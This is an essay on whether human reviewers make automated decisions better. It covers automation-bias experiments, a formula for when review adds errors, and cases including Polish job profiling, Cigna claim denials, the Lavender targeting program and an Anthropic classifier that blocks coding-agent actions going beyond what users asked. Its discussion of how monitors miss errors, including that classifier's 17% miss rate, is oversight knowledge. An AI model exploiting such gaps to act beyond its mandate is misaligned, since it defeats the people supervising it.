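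The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who did as many sums as they could in five minutes and then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train programs to predict from personal details who would work fast and who would repay. The "fair" programs used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" ones also used gender and nationality. The generic programs strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

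Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. About a third had no program to advise them, a third had a fair one, and a third had a generic one. The screen showed how each detail had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told those with a generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

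The professionals followed the generic programs as readily as the fair ones. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with a generic program favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair programs removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals often did not follow the program's advice, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it, whichever kind they had. Even when the program graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues who had no program.

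Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair programs to favour the applicants they already preferred. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices equally whether they had a fair program, a generic one or none. The EU Policy Lab (2025) says of the experiment that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". That is a reasonable conclusion about people who see six facts about an applicant and never learn how their choices turned out. A recruiter with full CVs, a telephone and a year's experience of the tool might do better. Participants interviewed afterwards asked for feedback on their choices and guidance on when to override the program. But they also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which feedback might not change.

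### Counting the reviewer's own mistakes

The professionals lost money by rejecting good advice, a loss that is easy to overlook if we count only the errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the fair hiring program has to accept or reject 1,000 applicants. It classified 84.5% of people correctly in the researchers' own checks, so at that rate it would get 155 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and catches half of those errors, but she also overturns 5% of the 845 correct results. That adds about 42 new errors, leaving a total of about 120. If she overturns 10% of the correct results instead, the total is about 162, which is more than the program would make without her.

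If the program is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct results, the share of results that are wrong after review is (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *a* × *f*. The reviewer reduces errors only if *d* ÷ *f* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). For the fair hiring program, she has to be about five and a half times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. The table gives the rounded number of errors in 1,000 cases for a reviewer who always catches half of the program's mistakes.

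| Program's accuracy | No reviewer | Reviewer overturns 5% of correct results | Reviewer overturns 10% of correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 155 | 120 | 162 |
| 91.3% | 87 | 89 | 135 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 104 |

If a program is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors still adds more errors than she removes if she overturns more than about one in 200 of its correct results. Moor imagined a similar case, a car that crashed more often when its drivers took over.

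The table also assumes that she keeps catching half of the errors as they become rarer, which is probably too generous. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

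Total errors can be the wrong thing to count. The generic hiring program's accuracy, 91.3% in the table, was higher because it used gender and nationality. A government that wants reviewers to protect women from discrimination can't judge them by accuracy, because the discriminatory program scores higher on it.

Some errors are also much worse than others. Suppose the lieutenant's weapon proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them on the wrong vehicle, and she cancels 5 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 correct ones. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 23, but it saves five drivers, while 18 launchers escape. Her commander might think this a good trade on a quiet road and a terrible one while the launchers are shelling a town.

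### Knowing when to overrule

A good reviewer has to know when the machine is wrong, and researchers have studied who does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, identified aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

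People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed the most automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to an air-defence crew that has trained for months. But it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make a wary clerk overconfident.

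In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain.

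The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who can barely recognise a fake review have no good way of telling when the AI has misjudged one. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not, on average, improve the combined performance.

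Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone set a high standard, but it is the right one for judging a review requirement, because the law adds a person to a machine that could run without one. A job centre that has always relied on clerks, by contrast, may be glad of any combination that beats clerks alone. The experiments are also old in AI terms, and if programs have since overtaken people at more of these tasks, more of the tasks will now resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

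### Planted errors and newer systems

Since 2025, several researchers have planted errors in an AI system's advice and counted how many people noticed. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with a simulated AI recommender. People who worked alone, or with a recommender that had no racial preference, chose white and non-white candidates at the same rate. When the recommender preferred one group, people also favoured that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases.

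Experts can go wrong in the same way. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The sample was small, and a written case is easier to misdiagnose than a patient who can answer questions.

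In *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran a larger test of how asking a chatbot for help affected people's answers to reasoning puzzles, with 1,372 participants. When the chatbot was right, people who could use it scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it. When the researchers had secretly set it to give a wrong answer, people who could use it scored 15 points lower, yet consulting it still made them more confident. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done raised their scores but did not remove the effect.

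The researchers planted the errors, so these studies measure how many mistakes people miss, not how often a current system makes them. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer has to be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones to be of any use. Their mistakes may also be more persuasive, which would make them harder for the reviewer to catch.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission to take certain actions on their computers. Those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic thought people were growing tired of the prompts and had stopped reading them closely. It introduced a second program that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In the company's tests, this program blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions that really went beyond what the user had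 asked for. By the formula above, the program does far better than the reviewer in the table. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 17% figure is based on only 52 actions.

### A job centre, an insurer and a target list

Outside the laboratory, the easiest thing to count is how often reviewers change a result. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Critics blamed a lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the computer was objective.

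The figure alone does not prove that the clerks failed. If the program misjudged one person in 200, they may have changed about the right number of profiles. But if it misjudged one person in ten, they corrected at most 6% of its errors, even if every change they made was right.

ProPublica (2023) obtained internal records from the US health insurer Cigna, whose software compared each patient's diagnosis with the test the doctor had ordered and flagged claims where the two did not match a list. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused payment on more than 300,000 of the flagged claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

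Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. Patients could still be left with the bill, and although they could appeal, a company document estimated that only 5% would. Many American states expect a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds, so the doctors may have been there mainly to satisfy the law. A reviewer who signs refusals in batches is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

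The weapons case is more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the Gaza war the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

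The army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Nobody outside the army has been able to test either account.

If the officers' account is accurate, the time spent on review was only part of the problem. They said the check consisted mainly of confirming that the target was a man. Spending longer on that check would not have caught mistakes such as targeting a man who shared a name with a militant or was using a phone that a militant had once owned, both of which the program made.

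### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that demanding better oversight can itself do harm. He examined 41 policies, most of which forbade solely automated decisions, stressed that officials were free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". He thought the evidence showed that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them.

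The policies therefore fail to protect people, and in Green's view they also make bad systems easier to adopt. A government can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The vendor can say its product only gives advice. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, even though its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. It accepted a tool that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. If research showed that judges rarely depart from such scores, much of the court's reasoning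 would be in doubt.

Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify the algorithm and also produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan before the system went into use.

His argument is strongest where the review was never going to work, as at Cigna. It is weaker where a government would have bought the system anyway. Poland might have sorted its unemployed by computer without clerks, and then even the 0.58% whose profiles clerks changed would have kept the ones the computer assigned. Whether an oversight rule makes bad systems more common depends on what officials would have done without it, which the experiments did not test.

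### Training, workload and proof

Many people who share Green's worries would rather improve the reviewers than give up on them. They usually propose training, which Article 26 of the AI Act adopts for overseers. The evidence for training is mixed. In 2010, after reviewing decades of research on pilots and other operators, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that experts showed it too. Qazi's findings on doctors are consistent with this, though the most knowledgeable people in Horowitz and Kahn's study did somewhat better than those who knew only a little.

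Training also assumes that the reviewer wants to find the errors. TechDispatch (2025), published by the EU's data-protection supervisor, lists some wrong assumptions about the people who operate these systems, including that they know what to do, can do it, and have "fitting intentions". The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had been told which program was biased. On this view, they lacked a strong enough reason to put that warning ahead of their loyalty to the firm.

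TechDispatch also recommends that organisations give overseers stable, healthy and fair working conditions. A limit on cases per hour would be easy to write and inspect, but expensive. At five minutes a claim, Cigna would have needed nearly 80 doctors working full time on refusals alone, which would remove much of the saving that made the software attractive. A limit also does not help if errors are so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them.

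Reviewers can lose their skill as well as their attention. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots, the doctors found such growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, but this is the kind of dependence that Weizenbaum feared.

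An organisation could also send people only the cases where they are likely to help. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies lending, calls human judgment indispensable in credit decisions, particularly in ambiguous cases. Suppose the fair hiring program could pick out its 200 least certain decisions, and 100 of its 155 errors were among them. The reviewer who catches half of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct results would fix 50 errors and introduce ten. The total would fall to 115, whereas it rose to 162 when she reviewed everything. This works only if the program tends to be less certain when it is wrong. It fails for confident errors, such as when the weapon classified drainpipes as a launcher with 91% confidence.

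The proposal closest to Green's is to require proof that oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* starts from the Uber crash in Arizona, where the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. A test drive with a few staged emergencies would have shown that nobody could respond in that time. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags and records how many each screener finds, which also keeps the screeners attentive.

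An employer could test its reviewers with planted CVs, and a bank with planted loan files, because somebody can decide beforehand which of the planted cases are wrong. This would be harder with a target list. The army would need images of men it knows are civilians, and the mistakes that matter most may come from a pattern of phone use that it has not recognised as misleading.

Supporters of testing also have to decide what to do when the reviewers fail. Moor would be willing to let the machine run without them if it did better alone. Green would have the agency give up the system. The commander could slow the weapon down until her lieutenant passes. Machine error alone does not favour any of these options, since each might reduce mistakes. The choice depends on how good the machine is and what would replace it.

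Poland abolished the profiling system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministry regulation, had to specify which data job centres could collect. The ruling did not depend on how rarely clerks had changed the system's results.
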